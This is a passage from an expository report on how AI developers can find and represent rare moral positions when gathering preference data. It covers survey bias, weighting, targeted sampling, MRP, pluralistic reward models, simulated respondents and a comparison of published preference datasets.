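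| Survey | Responses | How people were invited | Overestimate in May 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Through Facebook | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | By text message and email | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | From a panel recruited by post | 4 points |

By April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses gave an estimate only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The smallest survey's 95% interval contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The polling firm recruited that survey's panel from a random sample of postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had no internet at home.

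In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) replied to an earlier draft that had put the effective sample size at 20. They helped run the Facebook survey and accept that it overestimated vaccination. But they had designed it to track changes and compare places, and they argue that no single number can show how good a survey is for every purpose. A random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as their survey did on one of its worst days, and 15,000 to 20,000 to match the survey by summer.

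Reinhart and Tibshirani also point out that Meng's formula assumes truthful answers. If unvaccinated people claimed to be vaccinated, the calculation would count the resulting error as a flaw in the sample. The two researchers raise the possibility that the Axios–Ipsos question made it easier for people to admit they hadn't been vaccinated, because it let them answer that they knew someone who had been.

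Later research supports both sides. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) found that the US Facebook survey was typically as accurate as a random sample of 15 people for estimating the vaccination rate, but as accurate as a random sample of about 10,000 for estimating its weekly change. If a survey's estimate is too high by the same amount every week, the error cancels out when one week's estimate is subtracted from another's.

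Something similar applies to rare positions. If a position spreads from 1% to 2% of the population and its holders keep joining the sample at 30% of the usual rate, its share of the sample will rise from 0.30% to 0.61%. The developer would correctly conclude that the position had become twice as common, but would not know how common it was.

False answers can also make a biased sample look accurate. If the same example has a false-positive rate of 0.7%, the survey will record a prevalence of 1%, but 70% of the people it counts as holding the position won't hold it, and most of the real holders will be missing from the sample.

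### What weights can repair

Researchers usually correct a lopsided sample by weighting it. If a group makes up 10% of the population but only 5% of the sample, each sampled member's answers count twice. This works if the members who took part have the same opinions as those who didn't.

Suppose 10% of people live in rural areas, where 5.5% hold a position, and 0.5% of everyone else holds it, so the overall prevalence is 1%. The table shows what a survey would find if rural people, people who hold the position, or both joined the survey at 30% of the usual rate.

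| Who joins less often | Unweighted estimate | Weighted by area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rural people | 0.66% | 1.00% |
| Holders, wherever they live | 0.30% | 0.31% |
| Both | 0.20% | 0.31% |

Weights correct the estimate completely in the first case but hardly at all in the second, because there the rural people who joined differ from their neighbours who didn't. If the sample includes nobody who holds the position, every set of weights gives an estimate of zero.

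Weights also make estimates less precise. The design effect is the factor by which a survey's design increases the variance of an estimate, compared with a random sample of the same size. For unequal weights it is roughly

*n* × (sum of squared weights) / (sum of weights)²

In the first row of the table, rural people have a weight of 3.1 and everyone else 0.93, so the design effect is 1.15. A sample of 1,000 is then about as precise as a random sample of 870. Anthropic's survey of 52,000 Americans had a design effect of about 1.9, so its effective sample size was only 27,000.

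That figure accounts only for the extra variance from weighting, whereas Meng's also includes bias, and the two can differ greatly. The Household Pulse had design effects of 4.4 to 4.8, so by the usual calculation its 75,000 responses gave an effective sample size of about 16,000. Its estimate of the vaccination rate was still off by 14 points.

One respondent's weight can change the estimated prevalence of a rare position. If one person in a sample of 1,000 holds the position and has a weight of 5, the estimate is 0.5%. If that person had skipped the survey, the estimate would have been zero.

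### How far opinion follows demographics

Many developers set quotas so that their raters match the population in age, sex, education or country. Like weights, quotas help when people in the same category think alike, but the evidence suggests that this is often only slightly true of moral judgments.

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) asked 4,309 people from eight world regions to rate how offensive various comments were and to answer a questionnaire about their moral values. When the researchers sorted people into six groups by their values, none of the groups matched a region. Ratings differed between regions, but people from the same region still disagreed a great deal. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and from 0.09 to 0.11 between each region and everyone else.

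In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 raters pairs of similar comments about different social groups and asked whether it would be unfair to delete only one of them. Age, politics and education made a significant difference to raters' own judgments, but gender and race did not. Raters whose education ended with high school had 0.79 times the odds of accepting unequal treatment, compared with raters who had a bachelor's degree.

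That is a modest difference. If 30% of graduates accepted unequal treatment, about 25% of the high-school group would. In a pool made up of only these two groups, correcting the share of graduates from 80% to 40% would lower the overall acceptance rate by two percentage points.

Matching several characteristics at once doesn't guarantee a good sample either. Yang and colleagues examined an Indian telephone survey of about 2,700 people a week. After weighting, it closely matched the census on age, sex, education and the share of people living in rural areas. It still overestimated the vaccination rate by 14 percentage points on average, and its estimates were typically about as accurate as those from a random sample of nine people. The survey had started from a random sample, so the error probably arose because the people who answered differed from those who didn't in ways the weights didn't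 cover.

None of these studies looked at rare positions, and some of those follow a particular characteristic closely. A quota for Jains would do far more to represent religious objections to killing insects than one for age or sex. But the developer has to know about that link beforehand, and the quota would do nothing for people who object to killing insects for other reasons. (The next section covers statistical models that adjust for many characteristics at once.)

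### Searching where holders are concentrated

If general recruitment finds too few people who hold a rare position, the developer can look for them deliberately in several ways. The cheaper methods generally require stronger assumptions.

Finding 400 holders of a 1% position in a random sample takes about 40,000 screening interviews. Suppose half of all holders belong to an identifiable 5% of the population, such as the residents of certain districts. The prevalence there is 10%, so 4,000 interviews in those districts are enough to find 400 holders. Detecting the position also takes about a tenth as many interviews, since 29 people from those districts give a 95% chance of finding at least one holder, compared with 299 from the whole population.

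But the 400 would represent only the holders in those districts. Holders elsewhere may have other reasons for their view, or hold it less strongly. To learn about all holders, the developer must also sample the other 95% of the population, where only 0.53% hold the view. Sampling the districts at a higher rate than the rest is called disproportionate stratification.

Oversampling the districts saves at most 28% of the interviews in this example, so the developer still needs about 28,700, some 5,400 of them in the districts. Kalton and Chen's *Geographic Oversampling for Race/Ethnicity Using Data from the 2010 U.S. Population Census* gives the formula for this maximum, which applies when a full interview costs no more than a screening interview. The interviews would include about 660 holders, whose answers need unequal weights because the developer sampled the districts more heavily. The design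 effect is 1.65, so the 660 give estimates about as precise as 400 holders sampled at random would.

| Share of holders in the identifiable 5% | Interviews for 400 holders there | Interviews for the precision of 400 random holders overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 8,000 | 36,600 |
| 50% | 4,000 | 28,700 |
| 75% | 2,700 | 18,500 |
| 90% | 2,200 | 10,800 |
| 100% | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Kalton and Anderson conclude that the method saves a lot of work only if the group is common in the places sampled more heavily and most of its members live there. The first condition alone isn't enough. In the second row, the position is ten times as common in the districts as it is nationally, but half of its holders live elsewhere, so thinly spread that finding them takes most of the work.

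The saving shrinks further if a full interview costs more than screening someone out, because the extra holders from the districts all need full interviews. If an interview costs ten times as much, the saving in the example falls from 28% to 22%.

Kalton and Chen's census figures show how this works for a real group. American Indians and Alaska Natives made up 0.9% of the US population in 2010. Almost a quarter of them lived on blocks where they were at least 60% of the residents, but 39% lived on blocks where they were less than 5%. Even with perfectly up-to-date data on every block, the largest possible saving was 45%, or 33% if a full interview cost ten times as much as screening. No census records who objects to killing ants, so a developer would have to guess where these people live from indirect signs such as religion or the number of vegetarian restaurants.

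### Screening in two phases

When full interviews are expensive, the developer can first ask a large sample one cheap question and then interview only those who seem to hold the position. Suppose the question costs $1 per person, an interview costs $40, and the question has the previous section's sensitivity of 90% and false-positive rate of 2%. Finding 400 holders then takes about 44,400 answers and 1,280 interviews, and costs about $96,000. Finding them without the question would take 40,000 interviews and cost $1.6 million.

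The method depends on the first question missing few holders. If one in 400 of the people it screens out is a holder, screening 40,000 people misses about 100 holders, or a quarter of all the holders of a 1% position. Kalton and Anderson cite this as roughly the most a screening question can miss before the method stops being economical. They also cite advice that the second phase should cost at least six times as much per person as the first, and preferably 40 times or more.

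False positives matter less because the interview will filter them out, so the first question should be broad. Kalton and Anderson describe a study of deafness in children that used a lower threshold for the hearing test at home than for the laboratory test. Similarly, a developer could first ask people whether killing an ant would bother them at all, then ask in the interview whether it is a serious wrong.

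One round of screening can also cover many positions. Asking 40,000 people 50 short questions each would find about 400 holders of each position with 1% support, if people were willing to answer that many questions.

But both phases miss people who ignore the screening question. A British survey of disabled people mailed its first questionnaire to 250,000 households, and 86% responded. That is an excellent response rate, but the 14% that didn't respond are a much larger group than the holders of a 1% position, and could include all of them.

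### Going through organisations

Community organisations may already know many people who hold a rare position. A developer that wants to hear religious objections to killing insects could ask Jain temples to invite their members, which would take far fewer contacts than screening the public. People who would ignore an AI company may also respond to an invitation from someone they trust.

Members of an organisation often won't resemble the people outside it who hold the same position, so recruiting through it can give a skewed sample. People who join a campaign group probably feel more strongly than those who merely agree with it, and they may have learned the group's arguments. Recruiting through a temple would also miss secular people who object to harming ants just because they think ants suffer.

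Kalton and Anderson recommend adding a sample of the general population. They describe a 1960s study of deaf people in Washington, in which researchers compiled a list from schools, social agencies and organisations for the deaf. The researchers included every eligible person on the list, and also sampled one in 120 of the area's population to find people the list had missed.

The combined samples must be weighted because people on the list can be invited through either one. Suppose a developer invites one in ten temple members and one in 1,000 members of the public. A temple member who holds the position has about a 10.1% chance of being invited and gets a weight of 9.9. A holder outside the temples has a 0.1% chance and gets a weight of 1,000, counting about as much as 100 holders who are members. Estimates for all holders will therefore be very imprecise unless the general sample includes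 a fair number from outside the temples.

The number of organisations also matters, since people from the same temple tend to think alike. The earlier formula for repeated answers from one person applies here too, with each temple in place of a person. If the correlation between the answers of two people from the same temple is 0.05, 400 holders from ten temples are equivalent to about 136 independent ones, while 400 from 100 temples are equivalent to about 348. So it is better to invite a few people from each of many organisations.

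### Asking holders to find other holders

In referral sampling, also called snowball sampling, the developer asks each person who holds a rare position to name others who hold it, then contacts them and asks the same question. This may be the only affordable way to reach a very small group. If one person in 100,000 holds a position, screening would take about 40 million interviews to find 400 holders.

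Recruiting by referral only works if the people who hold a position know each other. Members of a small religious community usually do, but people who have privately concluded that killing ants is wrong may never have told anyone, in which case referrals will not reach them.

Even among the people it can reach, referral sampling favours those with many contacts. Suppose half of the people who hold a rare position each know nine others who hold it, the rest know only one, and each person's chance of being referred is proportional to their number of contacts. Then 90% of the recruits will come from the well-connected half. Kalton and Anderson warn that the developer can't correct for this with ordinary weights, because it doesn't know anyone's chance of selection. They consider the method better suited to exploration than to statistics.

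In a later version, respondent-driven sampling, researchers ask recruits how many other holders they know and give less weight to those who know many. This can reduce the bias if recruits report their contacts accurately and the referral chains run long enough, but it still misses anyone who knows no other holders. Paying for referrals gives people a reason to recruit friends who only pretend to hold the position, so the checks from the previous section matter more.

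A developer that wants to know whether a position exists, or why people hold it, can accept these biases. It may learn more about people's reasons from twenty referred holders than from 400 brief answers to a screening survey. But it can't estimate prevalence from the referred holders, because it contacted only people it already expected to hold the position.

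## Using models to extend a small sample

A careful search may still find only a few people from a small group. A statistical model can estimate what the rest of the group thinks by using other people's answers, and a language model can answer in place of people nobody asked. Both methods are least reliable for people who differ from those the developer has already heard from.

### Borrowing from larger groups

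Suppose a developer surveys 10,000 Americans and divides them by state, six age groups, sex and four levels of education. That makes 2,400 groups of about four respondents each. If 1% of people hold a position, about 96% of the groups will contain no respondent who holds it, so a group's own answers are nearly useless for estimating how common the position is in that group.

Political scientists usually solve this with multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which *Bounding MrP* (2026) describes in two steps. First, a regression model estimates each group's opinion from its own answers and those of other groups. Then the researcher weights the estimates by census counts and averages them, so a group that makes up 3% of a state gets 3% of the weight.

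The borrowing happens in the first step. In slides on the method, Si gives an approximate formula for each group's estimate:

(group's own average + *δ* × overall average) / (1 + *δ*)

Here *δ* is the variance of opinion within the group, divided by the product of the number of group members in the sample and the variance between groups. A group with few members in the sample has a large *δ*, so its estimate stays close to the overall average.

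This works well for ordinary groups. Suppose opinion is evenly split, states typically differ from the national average by 5 points, and a state has 100 respondents. The average of the state's respondents and the national average are each typically off by 5 points as estimates of the state's opinion. *δ* is 1, so MRP takes the midpoint of the two, which is typically off by 3.5 points.

But the formula's estimate for a group with very unusual opinions is far too close to the population average. Suppose 40% of a small religious community hold a position that 1% of the whole population holds, and 40% of the community's members in the sample hold it too. The table shows the formula's estimate for the community.

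| Members in the sample | Estimate if groups typically differ from the average by 2 points | Same for 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 6.6% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 37% |

If the sample includes ten members of the community, four of whom hold the position, the model may estimate that the community hardly differs from everyone else.

A better model reduces the problem. MRP pulls a group's estimate towards what the regression predicts for people like its members, as *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019) explains. If the regression includes religion, the estimate for a small group of young Jains will draw mainly on data from older Jains. But the developer must know beforehand that religion matters, and must have population counts by religion, which the US census doesn't collect. *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel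 Regression and Poststratification* (2020) found that when the predictors explain little of the difference between groups, the estimates can be too similar to one another. Predictors are probably usually this weak for rare moral positions, since age, sex and education predict moral judgments poorly.

Election forecasts show the same pull towards the average. When the polling company Survation (2025) reviewed its MRP forecast for the 2024 UK election, it found that the model had underestimated the Greens and the Scottish National Party where they were strong. To counteract such errors, YouGov added an "unwinding" algorithm based on historical data to its own forecast. A developer can't do the same for moral positions, because there is no equivalent of an election result to show how many people think, for example, that killing ants is wrong.

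MRP can still work for small groups. *Treatment effect estimation with Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2021) tested several methods on groups as small as 1.3% of the population. Methods based on decision trees pulled the groups' estimates too close together, while one version of MRP gave 95% intervals that contained the true value about 95% of the time. But in a post published by Gelman (2013), the political scientists Buttice and Highton wrote that MRP's performance varies greatly with about 1,500 respondents, and that researchers can rarely tell from a single survey how good the estimates are.

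The developer can also pull the groups' estimates together less strongly. *New Important Developments in Small Area Estimation* (2013) distinguishes between estimating each group well, showing accurately how widely the groups differ, and ranking them correctly. The usual estimates are best for estimating each group but make the groups look too similar. Giving each group's own average the square root of its usual weight restores the right spread. In the table's example with 100 members and a typical difference of 2 points, this raises the estimate from 6.6% to about 16%. It also makes the estimates for ordinary groups noisier, so some will look extreme by chance.

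### Sharing data between groups in reward models

A reward model trained on everyone's choices also pulls small groups towards the average. Suppose 1% of raters pick the ant-sparing answer 95% of the time, and everyone else picks it 10% of the time. Raters as a whole will pick it about 11% of the time, and a single reward model will learn that rate for everyone. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved in *MaxMin-RLHF* that the model's error for a group is at least proportional to how much the group's preferences differ from those of the other groups, weighted by the other groups' sizes.

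"MaxMin-RLHF" trains a separate reward model for each group, then adjusts the chatbot to raise the score of whichever group it serves worst. If the developer doesn't know who belongs to which group, an algorithm sorts the raters by their choices, which has the limits described earlier for people who answer only once. The paper reports that this method improved results for minority groups by over 33% without making them worse for the majority.

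Each reward model learns only from its own group, which is a weakness when the group is small. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated one of the experiments with smaller minorities and found that the method served both groups similarly well only when the minority share was at least about 20%. The theoretical limit on a reward model's error shrinks with the square root of the number of choices it learns from. If a group supplies 100 of 10,000 choices, the limit for its model is ten times as high as for a model that learns from all of them.

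SharedRep-RLHF lets small groups use other people's data. It assumes that all groups judge answers by the same features, such as length or politeness, but give them different weights:

group's reward model = shared features × group's weights

The algorithm learns the features from everyone's choices and each group's weights from that group's own choices. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a limit on the error that depends on the size of the whole dataset and not on the size of the group. This limit can't hold for a group with no data, because there would be no choices to learn its weights from, but learning a few weights takes much less data than learning a whole reward model.

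They tested the method with simulated preferences. In one task, the model wrote film reviews. The majority wanted concise reviews, while the minority put 30% of the weight on conciseness and 70% on a positive tone. In the other, the model solved school maths problems. The majority mainly wanted short solutions, the minority wanted solutions with guiding questions, and both put 20% of the weight on correctness. The table shows the average score by the minority's standards. A model trained on the minority's true preferences scored 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for maths.

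| Minority share | Reviews: separate models | Reviews: shared features | Maths: separate models | Maths: shared features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

With a 1% minority, sharing features recovered a little under half of the shortfall in both tasks. With larger minorities, separate models did better than sharing in maths, as expected if sharing helps a group only while it has little data of its own. The separate models did better in maths with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, so the results may vary a lot between training runs.

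Other people's choices can only help a model estimate a minority's views if they reveal the features that matter to that minority. Choices about harming dogs or cattle could teach a model to recognise harm to animals, and a few choices by people who object to killing ants would show how much weight they give to that harm. But a Jain who avoids root vegetables cares whether eating a plant destroys it. If nobody else's choices depend on that, the model can't learn it from them.

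Serving the worst-off group also requires knowing which group that is. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate that the extra data needed to identify it can grow with the fourth power of 1/Δ, where Δ measures the gap between that group and the next worst-off. At that rate, a gap half as large would require 16 times as much extra data.

### Predicting individual raters

A developer can train a model to predict each rater's answers instead of sorting people into groups. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, the October 2026 study mentioned in the first section, compared 15 algorithms for this on 46 datasets. For each rater, it calculated how often other people rated the same texts differently.

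Each additional standard deviation of disagreement raised the squared error by 2.5% of the squared length of the scale. A typical error of 25 points on a 100-point scale would rise to about 30. The estimated effect of answering a smaller share of the items was 25 times smaller and not statistically significant. The result for disagreement held when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms.

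Some of this effect may come from careless raters, who answer at random and so disagree with others and are hard to predict. But if people who hold rare positions are also hard to predict, asking them more questions of the same kind may not help much.

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, described each rater in words. One language model read some of a person's answers and wrote a short profile of their values, such as "high tolerance for offensive language". A second model used the profile to predict the person's other answers. The researchers measured how much the profile improved these predictions over knowing nothing about the person, and compared that with the improvement from giving the second model the original answers.

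In the four largest of six datasets, profiles written by the best model kept over 70% of the improvement. Demographic details helped little except in a survey of US political opinion. When people were sorted into a few types, two profiles were enough to keep 60% of the improvement for ratings of toxic chatbot conversations and 51% for the political survey. Sorting kept much less for hate speech and a large set of moral judgments.

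These percentages are averages over all raters, so they could be high even if profiles failed completely for a small group. If profiles kept 71% of the improvement for 99% of people and none for the rest, the average would still be 70%. Sorensen and colleagues leave the question of who can be represented well to future work, and they expect worse results for values that are hard to express in ordinary language.

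People can read and correct profiles, which is an important advantage for rare positions. A model that has seen a Jain's answers about ants might write "cares about animal suffering" in the profile. The person could change this to "avoids taking any life, including a plant's", and the model might then correctly predict their view on root vegetables after one conversation instead of hundreds of ratings.

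### Simulating people nobody asked

A language model can also play a respondent. The developer describes an invented person, such as a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio, and the model answers the survey as that person. Researchers call a set of these answers a silicon sample. It costs almost nothing to make one with a million invented people, but all the answers come from the same model, so its errors don't average out.

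In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) tested how well models reproduce the spread of moral opinion. Their Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, with 51,776 judgments by other users. They rewrote the dilemmas to make models less likely to recognise them, then asked each model about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it.

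The best single models were off by an average of 25 percentage points when predicting the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable. Mixing answers from several models reduced this error to 22 points. Models told to answer as a person of a particular age and gender did no better than the best models without those instructions. All the models did well when people mostly agreed, but the mixture was off by about 30 points on the most divisive dilemmas. Always predicting an even split would have been off by at most 10 points on dilemmas where the larger side had under 60%.

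The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Russo and colleagues sorted the reasons into 60 values, such as autonomy and honesty. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten.

A simple change reduced the models' average error from 22 points to 8, and from 24 to 11 on 300 new dilemmas. For each topic, the researchers counted how often people had appealed to each value, drew a few values at random in those proportions, and told the model to judge by them. The top ten values' share of the models' mentions fell to 51.3%, and the models used some values that had been almost absent before. However, this method requires people's reasons, and it can't supply a value that none of them mentioned. The dataset has only about 32 judgments per dilemma, so if 1% of people would judge a dilemma in some unusual way, there is a 72% chance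 that the dataset includes none of them.

### What the latest survey tests found

Simulated survey respondents have done fairly well in some recent tests. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a preregistered test, compared predictions for 22 questions with a real survey. When the questions were ranked by average answer, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.71. For three of four ways of grouping people, the simulation also predicted which questions would divide the groups and in which direction. Some individual predictions were still far off. For example, it predicted that Black respondents would keep their windows open for less time than White respondents, but the actual difference was small and in the opposite direction.

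*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) simulated 2,012 World Values Survey respondents. The simulated respondents' average answers were more accurate for ethical norms than for immigration, but each one's pattern of answers overlapped with the real person's only around 40% of the time. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters.

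Simulated people tend to be too alike. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) calls low variance in their answers a consistent finding across studies. One likely reason is that a model tends to give everyone with the same description the answer that fits it, while real 45-year-old nurses in Ohio, for example, disagree about most things. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) examines this effect but cautions that it doesn't establish whether training on human feedback caused the low variance.

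When simulated answers vary too little, estimates of the tails are especially inaccurate. Suppose people rate how wrong it is to kill an ant from 0 to 10, and their answers follow a bell curve with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. About one person in 160 will give a rating above 8. If a simulation gets the average right but halves the standard deviation, that share falls to one in 3.5 million.

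Rare answers can disappear completely from simulated samples. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) found that when questions let people choose several options, there were some options that no simulated respondent chose. The simulation used only four facts about each person.

Unusual combinations of answers are also hard to reproduce. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) measured how far each real person's full set of answers was from that of the most similar simulated person. All six language models tested left some real people without a close match. In the main tests, the models did worse than a program that picked each answer at random, in proportion to how often real people gave it, and they always did worse than a standard statistical model that also reproduced how answers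 to different questions were related. Both alternatives used real people's answers to the same questions, which the language models didn't have, but a developer that already has those answers may not need the simulation.

The errors don't always go in the same direction. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) cites a test of 43 language models whose answers to a US government survey were more evenly spread than people's. If a model spread its answers evenly over five options, an option that 1% of people choose would appear to have 20% support. So a developer can't correct a simulation just by widening the spread of its answers.

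Training a model on real answers helps, but only partly. In the study with 22 questions, a model trained on an earlier survey could identify which questions had the most varied answers, but it still underestimated how varied they were. Researchers have also interviewed 1,052 Americans at length and built a simulated version of each. If 1% of people hold a position, about ten of those simulations would be based on people who hold it. The simulations can answer thousands of new questions, but this doesn't increase the number of people in the sample who hold the position.

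Few tests show how well simulations work for small groups. *Necessary for What?* (2026) compared simulated and real differences between groups, but only where the real survey had enough data, which excluded many small groups and combinations of characteristics.

### Summaries that leave people out

A developer that has consulted enough real people may still lose rare positions if it asks a language model to summarise their answers. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested this with 18 models and 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives.

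The researchers identified minority opinions in two ways. They asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and they used software to pick out the roughly 10% of answers with the most unusual content. The two methods mostly chose different people. Some people who felt they were in a minority had written fairly common answers, and one person who made an unusual argument linking tariffs to conversations about race didn't feel they were in a minority.

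The summaries represented both kinds of minority less well. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap for people who said they were in a minority was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For unusual answers, it averaged 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size had gaps of only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size can't explain the difference. The exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain because the scores came from a model that was trained on human ratings but had a correlation of only about 0.48 with human judgments.

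The gap of 0.08 is about as large as the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models. The effect could be stronger for rarer opinions, since a view held by 1% of people would appear in only about ten of 1,000 answers. Giving the models more answers may not help, because the quality of their summaries stopped improving at about 100 answers. It is safer to have the model code each answer separately, with a category for answers that don't fit, and then count the codes.

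### Testing a model on people it hasn't seen

A model's average accuracy is almost useless for judging how well it predicts rare positions. The table compares three models for predicting who holds a position shared by 1% of people.

| Model's prediction | Correct overall | Correct for holders | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody holds it | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Everybody holds it | 1% | 100% | 100% |
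| 1% hold it, and half of those predictions are right | 99% | 50% | 0.5% |

The first and third models have the same overall accuracy, but the first is useless. A developer should therefore keep some people who hold rare positions out of the training data and report the model's accuracy for them separately, along with its false-positive rate. Simulations should also be tested separately on rare positions. Kumagae and Kaneko's measure, for example, could show how far the holders of a rare position are from the nearest simulated person.

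SharedRep-RLHF scored its minorities separately, but their preferences were simulated. The study of summaries used real people, but its unusual opinions made up about a tenth of the total. Neither study shows how a model would treat a position held by 1% of real people.

If the model is right about half of the people who hold a position, the test needs 96 holders to measure that share with a margin of error of 10 percentage points, or 30 holders for a margin of 18 points. A random sample would need about 9,600 people to include 96 holders of a 1% position, and a sample that size can measure the position's prevalence to within a fifth of its true value without any model. So the model saves work only if the developer can recruit holders more easily than by random sampling, for example through temples, or if the results for one position also apply to others.

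A harder test is to remove everyone who holds a particular position from the training data and see whether the model ever produces that position. Passing would show that the model can suggest positions worth asking about, but not that anyone holds them, since a language model can describe the Jain view of insects from books.

Even a good model reduces the required sample only modestly. A developer can ask a random sample of people, use the model to predict the answers of a much larger group, and use the sample to correct the predictions. If the model predicts a share *R*² of the variance in who holds a position, the number of people the developer must ask falls by about the same share. The third model in the table has an *R*² of about 0.24, so estimating the prevalence of a position held by 1% of people to within a fifth of its true value would require about 7,200 people instead of 9,500.

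The same model would be far more useful for choosing whom to interview. Half of the people it picks are holders, so finding one takes about two interviews instead of 100. But it misses half of all holders, and those may well have the most unusual reasons for their view, so the developer should also interview some people the model didn't pick.

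## Checking what an existing preference dataset can and cannot show

A developer that can't afford to consult thousands of people will probably use someone else's published preference dataset. The number of comparisons in it is a poor guide to which moral positions it could contain. Anthropic's HH dataset, from 2022, has 169,352 comparisons, but *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of them came from only 28 people. If 1% of a population holds a position, a random group of 28 people from that population has a 75% chance of including nobody who holds it.

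Four questions are more useful:

- Whom did the researchers ask?
- How many people judged each item?
- Which options could they choose from?
- What did the researchers keep when they combined the answers?

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) sampled 94 papers and found that only 29 stated how many raters they had used. Most of those 29 had used fewer than 100.

### Four datasets compared

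For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, which dates from late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people. Of these, 1,396 went on to talk with chatbots about topics they chose, and scored up to four answers to each opening message from 1 to 100.

In DICES-350, the safety dataset that Pandita and colleagues resampled, all 123 raters judged the same 350 conversations.

Zhang and colleagues collected the Community Alignment dataset at Meta in 2025. It contains 233,319 comparisons in which 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose the best of four answers.

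The newest of the four is CoVal, which Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published at OpenAI in January 2026. It comes from the company's 2025 consultation of about 1,000 people. Participants ranked four answers to a prompt and rated criteria for a good answer, such as "State a clear moral objection to discriminating against women in hiring". They could also add their own criteria.

| | PRISM | DICES-350 | Community Alignment | CoVal |
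| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 123 | 3,603 in five countries | About 1,000 in 19 countries |
| People per item | 1 | 123 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | About 17 |
| Options | Up to four answers from 21 models | Ratings of a conversation's safety | Four answers, at least three of them written to differ | Four answers written from different viewpoints, plus criteria |
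| What the researchers kept | Every score, with a profile of the rater | Every rating | Every choice, 44% of them with a reason | All usable criteria in one version, at most four per prompt in the other |
| Rarest position with a 95% chance of a holder in the pool | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.08% | 0.3% |
| Same for a single item | 95% | 2.4% | 26% with ten people | 16% |

The last two rows come from solving the detection formula for the prevalence, which gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) for *n* people. They assume random sampling. None of the four pools is a random sample of the public, so the prevalence needed for detection is higher for any position whose holders are less likely to take part.

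A dataset's pool of raters can include many holders of a rare position even when most items are rated by none of them. Community Alignment's pool would contain about 36 holders of a 1% position, but an item with ten raters has a 90% chance of including no holder. In DICES, each item has many raters, but they are always the same people, so a position missing from the pool is missing from all 350 conversations. The chance of this is 29% for a given 1% position.

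In PRISM, each person judged only answers to their own messages, so the dataset records a position only if someone who holds it brings up the subject. The researchers encouraged this by asking for conversations about values or controversies, which make up 61% of the total. The topics included abortion, immigration and the ethics of killing. But each participant had only about six conversations, and someone who objects to killing ants could easily spend all six on other subjects.

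### Who joined, and what they talked about

PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries but lived in only 38. All spoke English and had signed up to Prolific. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 65% were White and over 40% came from the US or UK. That leaves fewer than 900 participants from all other countries.

Community Alignment is mostly in languages other than English, but its raters also had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and the researchers wanted raters to write their reasons in English. Only 8% of the American raters and 15% of the Indian ones had no education beyond secondary school. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that the researchers helped them by video call, but this age group still made up only 4% of the Indian sample.

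The researchers ran a second round of recruitment and then selected 2,215 people whose age, gender and ethnicity roughly matched their countries' populations. They could not match education as well. In this smaller pool, the rarest detectable position is one held by 0.14% of people, up from 0.08%, and the matching may not help much because demographics predict moral judgments poorly.

They also removed more than 350 raters who repeatedly failed quality checks, including checks of their written reasons. This presumably removed careless raters and AI-written answers, but it may also have removed some sincere raters who write English badly.

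A large pool is still of little use if the items don't concern morals. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) filtered examples from three datasets by the claims they contained, then classified them. It found moral or interpersonal content in 30% of the examples from Community Alignment, 18% from Chatbot Arena (a public site for comparing chatbots), and 13% from HH.

Community Alignment probably lacks multiple ratings on the moral subjects where they would be most useful. The items with ten or more raters use prompts that the researchers prepared with a language model, which they told to avoid politics, health, hate speech and human rights, among other subjects. Raters could raise such subjects in their own prompts, but nobody else judged those items. On abortion or immigration, the figure for a single item is therefore likely to be 95%, as in PRISM, rather than 26%.

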